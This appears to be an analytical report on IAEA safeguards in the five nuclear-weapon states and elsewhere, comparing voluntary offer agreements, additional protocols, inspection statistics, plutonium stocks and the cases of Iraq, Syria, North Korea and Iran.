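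Enrichment plants are awkward to inspect because the accounts can balance even if the operator is also enriching undeclared uranium. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, containing 7 kg of uranium-235. It could produce 120 kg of reactor fuel enriched to 4%, which contains 4.8 kg of uranium-235, and 880 kg of waste at 0.25%, which contains 2.2 kg. Inspectors can weigh the containers, measure the enrichment and confirm that the total is 7 kg. But that total would not change if the operator fed in undeclared uranium at night and removed the product before morning.

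Inspectors need to see the cascade halls, where pipes connect rows of centrifuges, to check that nobody has rearranged the equipment to make highly enriched uranium. These halls also hold the secrets that operators most want to protect. At Portsmouth the IAEA had what it calls limited-frequency unannounced access, so inspectors could enter the halls without warning, but only a limited number of times. Making highly enriched uranium would not in itself have breached the United States' agreement. The visits instead showed that the United States would accept inspections at its plant as intrusive as those at competing plants.

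In June 1985 the Department of Energy cancelled the centrifuge project. It removed the nuclear material in July, and the United States then took the plant off the list. Shipping the uranium to another listed facility required only the usual accounting reports, while shipping it to an unlisted site required advance notice under Article 12.

If the Department of Energy had instead decided in 1984 to make uranium for warheads at Portsmouth, the United States could have notified the IAEA, delisted the plant and ended inspections there. The IAEA could still have reported that it had found no unauthorised withdrawal up to the day the plant was delisted.

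### The same plant in Japan

If the plant had been in Japan, the country's comprehensive agreement would have required it to give the IAEA design information as early as possible before any nuclear material arrived. Japan would have had no list of eligible facilities to put the plant on, and the IAEA would have had to apply safeguards whether or not the plant was commercially interesting. The inspections would have been much the same, including the surprise visits to the cascade halls.

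If Japan had enriched uranium to 90% there for a bomb, it would have broken both its safeguards agreement and the NPT, even if it had given notice. Paragraph 14 of the comprehensive model lets a state take material out of safeguards for a military use that is not explosive, such as a submarine reactor. To do that, Japan would have had to show that the use did not conflict with any promise to use the material peacefully, and agree on arrangements with the IAEA. Safeguards would have resumed once the material returned to peaceful use.

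Closing the plant in 1985 would not have released the uranium from safeguards either. They would have continued to apply at its next location in Japan. Safeguards end only when material has been used up, has become too dilute to matter or is practically impossible to recover, or when another country receives it and takes over responsibility.

### How the five agreements differ

The American and British offers cover all civilian facilities except those the government excludes for national security. France, Russia and China instead choose which facilities to include. The Soviet agreement, which Russia took over, covers only the peaceful facilities that Moscow designates (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985*, 1985). China offered "certain" civilian facilities, according to the French version of its agreement (IAEA, *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de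 Chine*, 1989). Russia and China do not need a national-security exclusion because neither has promised to list any particular facility.

France similarly asked for a text that would not affect, even indirectly, any material it had not offered, according to the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1977)519* (1977). It also wanted the IAEA to verify the work of Euratom's inspectors rather than build a separate system.

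| State | What it offers | Who may remove it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | All facilities except those with direct national-security significance | The United States, as it deems appropriate, with advance notice except for facilities in exceptional circumstances |
| United Kingdom | All nuclear material in civil facilities, subject to national-security exclusions | The United Kingdom, for national-security reasons, with advance notice |
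| France | Nuclear material that France designates | France, which decides what remains on offer |
| Russia | Peaceful facilities that Russia designates | Russia, as it deems appropriate, with advance notice except in exceptional circumstances |
| China | Peaceful facilities that China designates | China, as it deems appropriate, with advance notice except in exceptional circumstances |

Russia and China can withdraw material without advance notice, even from a facility that stays on the list. The United States can do this only when it delists the whole facility. In practice the difference is small, since a US government that wanted to withdraw material quickly could delist the facility. The IAEA also needs Russia's or China's consent to take either to arbitration, whereas it could take the United States or Britain without their consent.

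The Soviet Union, like the United States, promised to follow the procedures that apply in non-nuclear-weapon states. China agreed only to the procedures set out in its own agreement. These largely copy the usual ones, but China has not tied itself to what inspectors do elsewhere. Its agreement also runs indefinitely, rather than for as long as China belongs to the NPT, because China had not joined the treaty when it signed the agreement.

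The preamble to China's agreement recalls another promise, that China will use imported nuclear material and equipment only for peaceful purposes. A supplier can therefore get an assurance that the voluntary offer does not give. Article 22 helps China keep such promises by letting it ask the IAEA to apply safeguards to the imported material, or to an equivalent amount, if it tells the agency of a supply agreement that requires them.

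### Britain after Euratom

*BREXATOM* (2019), a research paper on Britain's departure from Euratom, notes that Britain's original agreement, to which Euratom was a party, already let Britain withhold material "for national security reasons only". The replacement came into force at 23:00 on 31 December 2020, as the original ended, leaving no gap in coverage. Its text is in the IAEA's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2021).

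Britain's duties to the IAEA changed little. It must keep its list of facilities up to date. It may delete a facility or withdraw material only for national-security reasons, and it must give advance notice even in unusual circumstances. On paper this rule is stricter than the American one, although no outside body reviews Britain's reasons. Because the list can include parts of facilities, Britain can offer the civilian section of a site and keep inspectors out of the rest.

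The larger change was that Euratom's inspectors left. They had worked at British civil sites under European law, whether or not the IAEA selected those sites, and they still work in France. A domestic regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), took over in Britain, and the government committed to matching Euratom's system in effectiveness and coverage. The ONR's *Voluntary Offer Agreement* says that it sends the IAEA accounting reports and basic design information for every facility on offer. The United States has to send such reports only for facilities that the IAEA has selected for full safeguards or for the protocol.

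A state that doubts Britain's civil nuclear accounts now has less outside checking to rely on. At facilities the IAEA has not selected for inspection, the main inspectorate is the British government's own.

### Additional protocols

All five nuclear-weapon states have also signed additional protocols. A state with a comprehensive agreement that signs an additional protocol must accept every measure in the model protocol. Nuclear-weapon states may instead choose which measures to accept, according to the IAEA's *More on Safeguards agreements*.

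The United States accepted the most, adopting the full model text with an added national-security exclusion. It declares fuel-cycle research, the manufacture of specialised equipment, uranium mining, and imports and exports, among other things, and inspectors may ask for access to settle questions about these declarations. The exclusion lets it refuse access to activities of direct national-security significance, and to places and information connected with them. The United States signed the protocol in 1998 but did not bring it into force until 2009, after Congress passed a law to implement it and federal agencies wrote the regulations.

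The exclusion lets the United States refuse a visit without having to give the IAEA another way to answer its question. Managed access, which the model protocol allows in every state, is more limited. An operator may cover a machine or steer inspectors around a sensitive area, but has to make a reasonable effort to answer their question in some other way.

China's protocol came into force in March 2002, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, and Russia's followed in 2007. Their reporting duties are much narrower, mainly covering nuclear trade and cooperation with non-nuclear-weapon states, and they give inspectors little of the extra access in the model protocol. The French and British protocols also concentrate on dealings with those states. Britain replaced its protocol when it left Euratom, and the new one took effect on the same day as its new safeguards agreement, according to a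 treaty text published by Lexaris.

The narrow protocols make more sense as a way to monitor other countries. The IAEA uses Japan's additional protocol to look for hidden nuclear work there. Looking for hidden weapons work in China would serve no purpose under China's safeguards agreement, which such work would not breach. But if China reports selling equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state, the IAEA can compare that report with the buyer's declarations. If the buyer has not declared the equipment, that may be the first sign of an undeclared plant.

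## How much inspection do the nuclear-weapon states receive?

The nuclear-weapon states receive very little inspection by number of facilities. In 2018 the five governments had 417 facilities on their lists, and the IAEA had selected 11 of them. But those 11 facilities held about 87 tonnes of separated plutonium, enough for more than 10,000 bombs by the IAEA's measure. Most of the plutonium was in Britain and France, where the IAEA also carried out most of its inspections in the five states.

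### Where the material is

The newest estimates of world stocks come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent nuclear experts. According to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. Neither figure includes material in fuel that has been in a reactor.

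Most highly enriched uranium is military. About 1,100 tonnes is in weapons or available for them, and much of the rest is fuel governments have set aside for naval and research reactors. Non-nuclear-weapon states hold about 4 tonnes, all of it under safeguards. IPFM counts 3.8 tonnes under safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states, all of it in France, where Euratom inspects it. The IAEA had no highly enriched uranium under its voluntary offer agreements at the end of 2018, 2019 or 2023.

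About 430 of the 570 tonnes of plutonium, however, is not directly available for weapons. Some of this came from civil power reactors, and some is former weapons material that governments have declared surplus. The table gives tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2024, except for China's civil figure, which is from 2016, the last year for which it reported one. The figures for plutonium each state owns come from SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*, and those for foreign-owned plutonium come from IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

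| State | In or available for weapons | Other plutonium it owns | Foreign plutonium it stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.9 | 0.04 | None reported |
| France | 6 | 99.25 | 14.45 |
| Russia | 88 | 106.1 | None reported |
| United Kingdom | 3.2 | 116.8 | 24.1 |
| United States | 38.4 | 49.4 | None reported |

Nearly all the foreign plutonium belongs to Japan, which sent spent fuel to Britain and France for reprocessing. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes but keeps only 8.6 tonnes at home. Based on the figures in the table, about 96% of the world's separated plutonium is inside the five nuclear-weapon states, so the comprehensive agreements cover very little of it.

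### Inspections in 2018 and 2019

The IAEA gives inspection figures for each nuclear-weapon state only to its member governments, in a restricted annual report, but the reports for 2018 and 2019 have appeared online. The table combines figures from the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) and the following year's report, IAEA (2020). These appear to be the newest public figures for each state.

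| State | Eligible facilities, 2018 | Selected, 2018 | Inspections, 2018 | Days in the field, 2018 | Inspections, 2019 | Days in the field, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 25 | 3 | 7 | 170.5 | 8 | 172 |
| France | 17 | 3 | 19 | 223 | 23 | 185 |
| Russia | 22 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 1 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 61 | 3 | 39 | 307 | 43 | 318.5 |
| United States | 292 | 1 | 4 | 33 | 4 | 23.5 |
| Total | 417 | 11 | 70 | 747.5 | 79 | 711 |

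Days in the field include travel and rest; the inspections themselves took 397 person-days in 2018, roughly a year of full-time work for two people. In 2019 the IAEA again selected 11 facilities, but the number of eligible facilities fell to 400, mainly because the American list shrank to 273.

The number of eligible facilities is a poor basis for comparing the five states, because each government decides what to offer. The United States lists nearly its whole civil nuclear industry, including its power reactors. France has more than 50 power reactors but had only 17 facilities of any kind on its list. The share of listed facilities selected for inspection was much higher in France (3 of 17) than in the United States (1 of 292), partly because France offers so few.

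The inspections cost the IAEA about €4.6 million in 2018. For 2019, the IAEA estimated the cost to its regular budget at €2.19 million in Britain, €1.4 million in France and €794,000 in China. Together, these three sums are about 3% of the agency's verification spending from that budget. Contributions from outside the regular budget covered the inspections in Russia and the United States. By inspecting only selected facilities, the IAEA has avoided the doubling of its safeguards budget that its members feared in the early 1970s.

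The additional protocols led to almost no visits. Inspectors used them twice in France in 2018 and not at all in the five states in 2019. The IAEA received much more information through written reports, mostly from Britain, which reports on every facility it offers. In 2018 Britain sent 380,230 "reporting units" on changes in its stocks, compared with 65,274 from France, 38,636 from the United States, 1,011 from China and none from Russia. The IAEA can check these reports for inconsistencies, but without inspections it cannot compare them with the material itself.

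The report for 2019 also states, unusually, that no material was withdrawn from safeguards at the selected facilities in France, Russia, Britain and the United States. It doesn't mention China, which suggests that China did withdraw some. Any withdrawal may have been routine, since an enrichment plant has to ship its product somewhere and few Chinese facilities are under safeguards.

### Where the inspectors went

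There are no public inspection counts by state for 2023, but the IAEA named the ten selected facilities in the annex to its annual report.

| State | Selected facilities in 2023 |
|---|---|
| China | The HTR-PM power reactor in Shandong and an enrichment plant in Shaanxi |
| France | The La Hague reprocessing plant, the Melox fuel plant and the Georges Besse II enrichment plant |
| Russia | A uranium store at Angarsk |
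| United Kingdom | The Capenhurst enrichment plant and two plutonium stores at Sellafield |
| United States | A plutonium store at the Savannah River Site |

The types of facility are the same as in 2018 and 2019, except that the IAEA also selected a research reactor in those years, evidently in China. If the other sites were the same, the figures by state and by type of facility imply that in 2018 inspectors made 21 visits to the two Sellafield stores, 18 each to Capenhurst and Georges Besse II, 6 to the Shaanxi enrichment plant, 4 to the Savannah River store, and one each to La Hague, Angarsk and the Chinese research reactor. Enrichment plants and stores received 68 of the 70 inspections.

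Inspectors made 21 visits to Sellafield, reaching each store about every five weeks, close to the one-month detection goal for separated plutonium. They went to Savannah River only about once a quarter. Seals, cameras and other instruments can cover the time between visits, so the IAEA might still detect a removal there. Still, it is hard to conclude from these figures that the two countries' plutonium receives equal attention.

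Selection does not guarantee an inspection. Melox received no inspections in 2018, although the plant makes reactor fuel containing plutonium. In 2019, one inspector spent one day there. La Hague received one inspection of 12 person-days in each of those years.

La Hague handles far too much plutonium for a yearly inspection to track. Its two reprocessing lines can handle 2,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year, according to SIPRI, and such fuel contains about 1% plutonium. Even at half capacity, about 10 tonnes of plutonium would pass through a year. The IAEA has therefore probably selected only part of the site, as the agreements allow. It may be mainly interested in the cooling ponds, where spent fuel is stored. At the end of 2018, the selected facilities in the five states held about 161 tonnes of plutonium in spent fuel. Almost all of it must have been at La Hague, since no other selected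 site stored much spent fuel.

### Is this token inspection?

The word "token" seems fair for Russia. The only Russian site the IAEA inspects is a store at Angarsk, where Russia keeps low-enriched uranium in reserve for foreign buyers whose supply fails. Inspecting it took six person-days in 2018. Russia also has the world's largest stock of plutonium and about half of the five states' enrichment capacity, and the IAEA inspects neither. SIPRI notes that Russia does not offer even its declared civil plutonium, now 66.1 tonnes, for IAEA safeguards.

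"Barely inspected" is also a fair description of the American nuclear industry. The American offer was meant to reassure foreign competitors, but in 2018, 2019 and 2023 no American power reactor, fuel plant or enrichment plant was under full safeguards. The only American site selected in those years was a government store for plutonium from the weapons programme. It holds about 3 tonnes, so inspecting it has some value for disarmament.

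China is a less clear case. Inspectors regularly visited its enrichment plant, and in 2018 and 2019 they went twice a year to check the design of the HTR-PM reactor, which was still under construction. But the IAEA inspects no separated plutonium in China, and China's civil stock may soon grow. SIPRI lists two new reprocessing plants near Jinta, in Gansu province, whose construction appears to be complete. Each could process 200 tonnes of spent fuel a year, separating about 2 tonnes of plutonium, or 250 significant quantities. It is uncertain whether the plants are civil or military. China last reported its civil plutonium stock for 2016, when it held 40.9 kg, so other governments may not learn how much the new plants produce.

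The phrase "barely inspected" is much harder to defend for Britain and France, which received 58 of the 70 inspections in 2018. At the end of that year, the selected facilities in the five states held 10,917 significant quantities of separated plutonium, or about 87 tonnes. The Savannah River store held about 3 tonnes of this. The rest must have been in Britain and France, because the Russian site is a uranium store and China had hardly any civil plutonium.

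By the end of 2023 the amount was almost unchanged, at 10,892 significant quantities. That was about 90% of all separated plutonium under IAEA safeguards. States with comprehensive agreements had a total of 1,221 significant quantities, or just under 10 tonnes, inside their borders. If the IAEA stopped inspecting in Britain and France, it would no longer check most of the separated plutonium now under safeguards, including much of Japan's.

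Even so, the 87 tonnes is only about 16% of the separated plutonium in the five nuclear-weapon states. It is a larger share of their civil plutonium, but still less than half. Based on SIPRI's figures for 2025, the three selected enrichment plants account for about a quarter of the five states' enrichment capacity. The selected share may be lower, because the IAEA may have selected only parts of the plants.

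The experts' figures for Britain are hard to reconcile with the IAEA's. Both IPFM and SIPRI class all 116.8 tonnes of British-owned plutonium as unsafeguarded, but the IAEA's list includes two plutonium stores at Sellafield. These stores seem likely to hold tens of tonnes of British plutonium as well as foreign plutonium. If they held only foreign plutonium, of which Britain stores just 24 tonnes, about 60 of the 87 tonnes would have to be in France, where inspectors visited the selected plutonium plants only once or twice a year.

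One explanation is that IPFM moved Britain's plutonium to the unsafeguarded column when Euratom's inspectors left and did not count the stores that the IAEA had selected. If so, its world total of 165 tonnes of plutonium under safeguards or monitoring is too low. Outsiders can't check this because the IAEA does not publish the amount at each site. Britain also has 501 kg of civil highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, and no international body has had it under safeguards since Britain left Euratom.

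### What Euratom inspects in France

France is now the only nuclear-weapon state in which an outside inspectorate covers the whole civil industry. The Euratom Treaty requires the European Commission to check that operators use nuclear material as they have declared. These checks cover French power reactors, research sites, fuel plants and stores, whether or not France has offered them for IAEA inspection. They therefore cover all 99.25 tonnes of France's own civil plutonium and the 3.8 tonnes of highly enriched uranium.

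The Euratom treaty exempts defence material from inspection once it is being processed for that purpose or is in a military establishment, so Euratom's inspectors stay out of the French weapons programme. At civil sites, they check whether material is being used as declared, but their task is not to prevent military use. The treaty does not forbid France to assign its own material to defence, unless a supplier's conditions rule this out.

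Still, a French operator that misreported its plutonium would face outside inspectors from Euratom, unlike a Russian or American operator at a plant the IAEA had not selected for inspection. Other governments may trust Euratom less than the IAEA because France is a member, and the Soviet Union used to object to this as self-inspection. But Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission, not the French government, so they are more independent of the state they inspect than Britain's national regulator is.

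### How the IAEA chooses

In the 1980s the IAEA rotated its full inspections among American power reactors and fuel plants, in keeping with its promise not to single out one American firm. A fuel plant would be under full safeguards for a time, then move to the lighter reporting regime while inspectors went on to a competitor. Over several years the IAEA could inspect every company without paying to inspect them all at once.

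That rotation has since ended. From 2014 to 2018, the IAEA's list of selected facilities in the five states had 11 entries every year except 2017, when it had 12. Inspectors spent between about 715 and 800 days a year in the field. By 2018 the list no longer included any American commercial plants, and inspectors were spending nearly all their time at enrichment plants and storage facilities.

A plutonium store is a bad candidate for rotation because inspectors who left and came back would have lost continuity of knowledge and might have to measure everything again. Inspectors lose less by leaving a fuel plant, because its material is usually low-enriched uranium and soon moves on to a reactor.

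The IAEA also has good reasons to choose stores for inspection. A few inspectors at Sellafield can check more separated plutonium than the agency finds in all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined. Some of the plutonium at Sellafield belongs to Japan, which has promised to keep its plutonium in peaceful use and would find that harder to show if nobody inspected the material abroad. The IAEA seems to have planned its work in Britain with particular care. According to its report for 2018, by the end of that year it had written a safeguards plan for Britain as a whole, which it had not done for any of the other four nuclear-weapon states.

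The enrichment plants fit the criteria that Australia and its allies proposed in the 1970s. They use sensitive technology and compete for foreign customers with plants in Germany and the Netherlands, which the IAEA must inspect. The HTR-PM in China also fits because its design is advanced. Its fuel comes in hundreds of thousands of small balls, so inspectors cannot count numbered assemblies as they do at most power reactors. Inspectors working there can learn how to safeguard such reactors before other countries build them.

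The same criteria don't explain why, in 2023, the IAEA had safeguards at Urenco's enrichment plants at Capenhurst, Gronau in Germany and Almelo in the Netherlands, but not at its plant in Eunice, New Mexico. Eunice sells the same service as the other three, and the American offer should cover it, since it is a civil plant. According to SIPRI, it has nearly the capacity of Capenhurst and is expanding.

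## Do inspections follow suspicion, material or legal status?

Nuclear inspections depend first on legal status, which decides which states must accept them. For decades, the type and amount of nuclear material in those states then decided how much inspection each received. Suspicion of a secret bomb programme also affects inspections, but less than most people would expect, and for a long time it hardly counted. The IAEA began to judge each state as a whole only in the 1990s, after it learned what Iraq had hidden.

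### Who has to accept inspectors

Iran and the Holy See have the same basic kind of safeguards agreement, because both joined the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states. The Holy See has no nuclear facilities, and nobody suspects it of wanting a bomb. It still sent the IAEA 14 declarations under its additional protocol in 2018, while China sent 11 and Russia 10.

Suspicion plays no obvious part in how the IAEA chooses which facilities to inspect in the nuclear-weapon states either. According to the IAEA's report for 2018, the agency considers whether inspecting a facility would meet an obligation under another agreement, whether inspectors would gain experience with new methods or equipment, and whether checking material before export would save work in the non-nuclear-weapon state that receives it. Suspicion would be a poor guide anyway, because these five states are known to have nuclear weapons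 and their safeguards agreements allow them to.

### One rulebook for every non-nuclear-weapon state

For many years inspectors followed the Safeguards Criteria, a common set of rules that specified what to check at each type of facility, how often and how thoroughly. These rules were based on the significant quantity and the detection times, so inspectors visited stores of separated plutonium far more often than stocks of low-enriched uranium. A given reactor would have received much the same visits in Sweden as in Iraq.

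Under such rules, the states with the largest nuclear industries receive the most inspection, however much other governments trust them. Japan, Canada and West Germany therefore took up much of the IAEA's effort. This continued after the IAEA stopped using the criteria. In 2018 inspectors spent 2,850.5 days in the field in Japan, 1,514.5 in Canada and 683 in Germany, together 37% of the world total. Japan alone took nearly four times as many days as the five nuclear-weapon states combined. Yet the IAEA had concluded that none of the three countries was hiding nuclear material.

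Canada shows how much reactor technology matters. It had 34 facilities under safeguards and Germany had 67, but Canada's inspections took more than twice as many field days, which include travel. Canadian power reactors are refuelled while running, so inspectors can't seal them and return at the next refuelling, as they can at most reactors elsewhere, and they have far more pieces of fuel to track. Germany's total is also lower because Euratom's inspectors share the work there and the trip from Vienna is short.

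Inspection effort also varies widely within countries, depending on the type of plant. In 2018, the 67 states in which the IAEA had the most confidence, together with Taiwan, had 219 power reactors and 10 reprocessing plants. Inspectors spent about 5 person-days on each reactor and about 45 on each reprocessing plant.

Under the uniform rules, a government could accept frequent inspections without feeling accused of anything, because neighbours with similar plants received the same inspections. The weakness was that the rules relied on what a state had declared, so a state with a small declared programme received few visits, whatever else it was doing.

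### What Iraq changed

Iraq was such a state. In the 1980s, inspectors visited its main nuclear centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with a mandate from the United Nations Security Council uncovered a large secret weapons programme, partly housed in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had given up soon after the Second World War.

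More frequent visits to the declared material would probably not have exposed this. The IAEA needed ways to look for things a state had not declared, and it began with the powers it already had. It started to take environmental samples and, later, to buy satellite images. It also introduced a new rule that a state must send design information for a new facility as soon as it decides to build. Previously, the deadline was normally 180 days before the facility was due to receive nuclear material. Iran stopped applying the new rule in 2021 and is the only state with a comprehensive agreement and significant nuclear activities that does not follow it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

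The additional protocol of 1997 expanded inspectors' powers by giving them a right of "complementary access", meaning short-notice visits to places such as uranium mines, equipment factories and undeclared buildings on a nuclear site. They made 183 such visits in 2018, in 51 states and Taiwan. Iran received 41 and Japan 24, so both suspicion and the size of a country's nuclear industry seem to have mattered.

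The protocol also made the broader conclusion possible. For a state with the protocol in force, the IAEA first checks that no declared material has gone missing. It then checks whether the state's declarations are consistent with inspection results, satellite images, trade data and other information. If inspectors find an inconsistency, they ask for an explanation or a visit. The IAEA draws the conclusion only when it has dealt with every inconsistency and found nothing that "in its judgement" would raise a proliferation concern.

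A state that earns the broader conclusion usually gets fewer inspections at its declared plants, under a regime the IAEA calls integrated safeguards. The agency reasons that diverted plutonium or uranium is of little use to a bomb-maker without somewhere secret to process it. If it is confident that no such place exists, it can check the declared material less often.

A state that once had a nuclear weapons programme can still receive the broader conclusion. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and later dismantled them, and Libya gave up a secret weapons programme in 2003. Both had the conclusion in 2018. A state without it is not necessarily under suspicion. In 2018, the 59 states that had an additional protocol but not yet the conclusion included Costa Rica, Fiji and Mexico as well as Iran and Iraq.

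### Planning for a whole state

The IAEA now draws up a plan for each state as a whole, called a state-level approach, instead of applying a fixed list to each plant. By the end of 2018, it had these plans for 130 states with comprehensive agreements, which held 97% of the nuclear material under such agreements.

Planning starts with what the agency calls acquisition path analysis. Analysts list the technically plausible ways the state could obtain one significant quantity of weapons-usable material and estimate how long each would take. A country with a large enrichment plant could rearrange its centrifuges to make highly enriched uranium, perhaps within months. A country with only a small research reactor might have to build a reactor and a reprocessing plant in secret, which could take many years.

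Routes that would take two years or less count as near term, those that would take two to five years as medium term, and the rest as long term. Detection goals are higher for short routes and for those that involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium or sensitive plants. Staff then set a target for detecting each step along a route and choose the inspections, samples or satellite images needed to meet it. Several officials and a committee review the plan before the head of the safeguards department approves it.

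This analysis asks what a state could do and how quickly, and leaves aside whether its government wants a bomb. Japan therefore still needs a lot of inspection, because it has enrichment and reprocessing technology. But plans also depend on what are known as state-specific factors, and some of these come closer to a judgement about the government. There are six:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the IAEA's latest conclusion for the state
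- the state's nuclear industry and technical abilities
- the quality of its national system for accounting for nuclear material
- the IAEA's ability to use particular methods there, such as cameras that send pictures to Vienna
- how well the state cooperates
- the IAEA's past experience in the state

### Russia's objection

Russia led the opposition to this approach at IAEA meetings between about 2012 and 2014. Its diplomats argued that the old criteria had been objective because they depended on material and facilities that anyone could count. They said that planning inspections around a whole state would let IAEA officials be lenient with some countries and strict with others for political reasons. Russia was also uneasy about the use of intelligence from other governments, which the accused state might not be able to see or answer.

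In two reports, in 2013 and 2014, the IAEA answered that the state-specific factors were technical and that it would assess them objectively. Between 2019 and 2023 it rewrote its procedure to limit personal judgement and help different teams reach similar results. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia, and from the European Commission helped define a model secret plant with standard processing times, so that analysts would not have to guess afresh for each country. In its 2025 report on strengthening safeguards, the IAEA says that the method lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination". It also points out that under the model comprehensive agreement it has always had to concentrate on material from which a state could readily make weapons.

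Russia's worry is reasonable for some of the factors, since two officials could look at the same late reports and refused visas and disagree about how well a state cooperates. The broader conclusion, which affects how much inspection a state receives, rests openly on the IAEA's judgement. The plans for individual states are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them. But returning to the old criteria would again let a state reduce its inspections by declaring less, which is the problem Iraq exposed.

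The new procedure has so far changed little in practice. For almost all of the first 45 states, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell. But these were the easy cases, because all of them already had the broader conclusion. The IAEA is still adapting the procedure for states without that conclusion, where accusations of bias would be more likely. It has not yet decided whether to use the procedure in the nuclear-weapon states, so Russia has been arguing mainly about how the IAEA inspects other countries.

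### Comparing the effort

A rough measure of how closely the IAEA watches each group is the number of days inspectors spend in the field divided by the amount of material under safeguards. The figures below come from the 2018 report, the newest public one with this much detail.

| States, by type of agreement | Field days | Significant quantities | Days per 1,000 quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nuclear-weapon states | 747.5 | 35,139 | 21 |
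| 67 states under integrated safeguards, and Taiwan | 8,875 | 159,794 | 56 |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 787.5 | 3,938 | 200 |
| 45 states with a comprehensive agreement but no additional protocol | 952 | 3,768 | 253 |
| 59 states with an additional protocol but no broader conclusion | 2,215 | 1,174 | 1,887 |

The IAEA spent about 34 times as many days per significant quantity in states it had not yet cleared as in states it had. This appears to support the common view, but Iran alone accounts for 1,867 of the 2,215 days in the last row. The other 58 states shared the remaining 348, and most of them had no nuclear facility to visit.

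The ratio also depends heavily on the kind of material. About 80% of the material in the states under integrated safeguards was plutonium in spent fuel or reactor cores. This plutonium amounts to many significant quantities but needs relatively little checking, because it sits in large, radioactive assemblies that are hard to steal and easy to count. In the nuclear-weapon states, 31% of the material was separated plutonium, compared with less than 1% under integrated safeguards. The figure for the nuclear-weapon states is 21, even though separated plutonium needs much more frequent checks and might be expected to raise it above 56.

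The ratio for the nuclear-weapon states is low partly because a few buildings hold nearly all of this plutonium. Checking a store with 5,000 significant quantities doesn't take a hundred times as long as checking one with 50, particularly if most of the containers stay under seal. But the figure of 21 leaves out all the civil material in facilities that the IAEA has not selected, and including it would lower the ratio further.

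Iran's figure is distorted in the opposite direction. The states in the last row had no separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium under safeguards at the end of 2018. Iran's enrichment plants kept inspectors busy because they could have made highly enriched uranium quickly, even though they held little material.

Comparing plants of the same type is fairer. This table shows the inspections at enrichment plants in 2018 and the person-days spent on the inspections themselves.

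| Enrichment plants in | Plants | Inspections | Person-days per plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 3 | 238 | 201 |
| Nuclear-weapon states (selected plants only) | 3 | 42 | 97 |
| States under integrated safeguards | 5 | 64 | 67 |
| Argentina and Brazil | 8 | 24 | 17 |

The plants differ greatly in size, and many in Argentina and Brazil are small, so minor differences in the table prove little. Still, a selected plant in Britain, France or China received at least as many person-days of inspection as a typical plant in Germany, Japan or the Netherlands. Legal status matters most in determining whether a plant is open to inspectors at all. Iran's plants received two to three times as many person-days as either group, which is hard to explain without suspicion.

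Even there, the number of visits depended on a political bargain. Under a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran accepted tight limits on its nuclear programme and extra monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA attributed 1,187 days in the field in 2018 to monitoring that deal, though some of those days may also be in the total above. It spent €17 million from its regular budget on its work in Iran that year, almost as much as in Japan, where it had six times as many facilities to cover.

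### Suspicion without access

A state under strong suspicion can also go uninspected. In 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely an undeclared nuclear reactor. The IAEA's board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011. In 2018, during Syria's civil war, inspectors spent no days in the country. The IAEA still concluded that Syria's declared material had remained in peaceful use, but noted that Syria had not answered its questions about the site.

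North Korea has had no inspectors since April 2009, although it has tested nuclear weapons. The IAEA spent about €1.5 million on the country in 2018, largely on satellite images and preparing to return. In both cases the agency had good reason to send more inspectors but could not do so without the government's consent.

Iran has since moved in the same direction. The IAEA stopped its inspections there when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran adopted a law suspending cooperation. A September agreement in Cairo set out how inspections could restart, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA (2025). But Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a new resolution on Iran's nuclear programme.

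The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped work there. It returned on 1 June for a three-day visit to the Bushehr power station. This was the only site it could access between the new attacks and its June report, although 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities had escaped damage in the 2025 strikes. Later in June, after Iran and the United States had signed a memorandum on ending the war, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to resume, as Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports. Inspectors did not get into the bombed sites, and by September the fighting had resumed.

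The board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 because Iran had cooperated poorly with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. According to the UK government (2026), the board then put off reporting Iran to the Security Council several times to give it a chance to change course. On 9 September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years. Associated Press' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 in favour and 3 against, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against and can veto any sanctions.

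Iran's ambassador said that the air strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". The danger was real enough that the IAEA itself withdrew. But it does not fully explain Iran's limits on inspection, because Iran let inspectors into Bushehr even though attacks had damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Iran has also withheld written reports on its uranium, which it could send without admitting anyone. It may fear that such reports would help an enemy choose targets, and it has told the IAEA that normal safeguards would be inconsistent with its security. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

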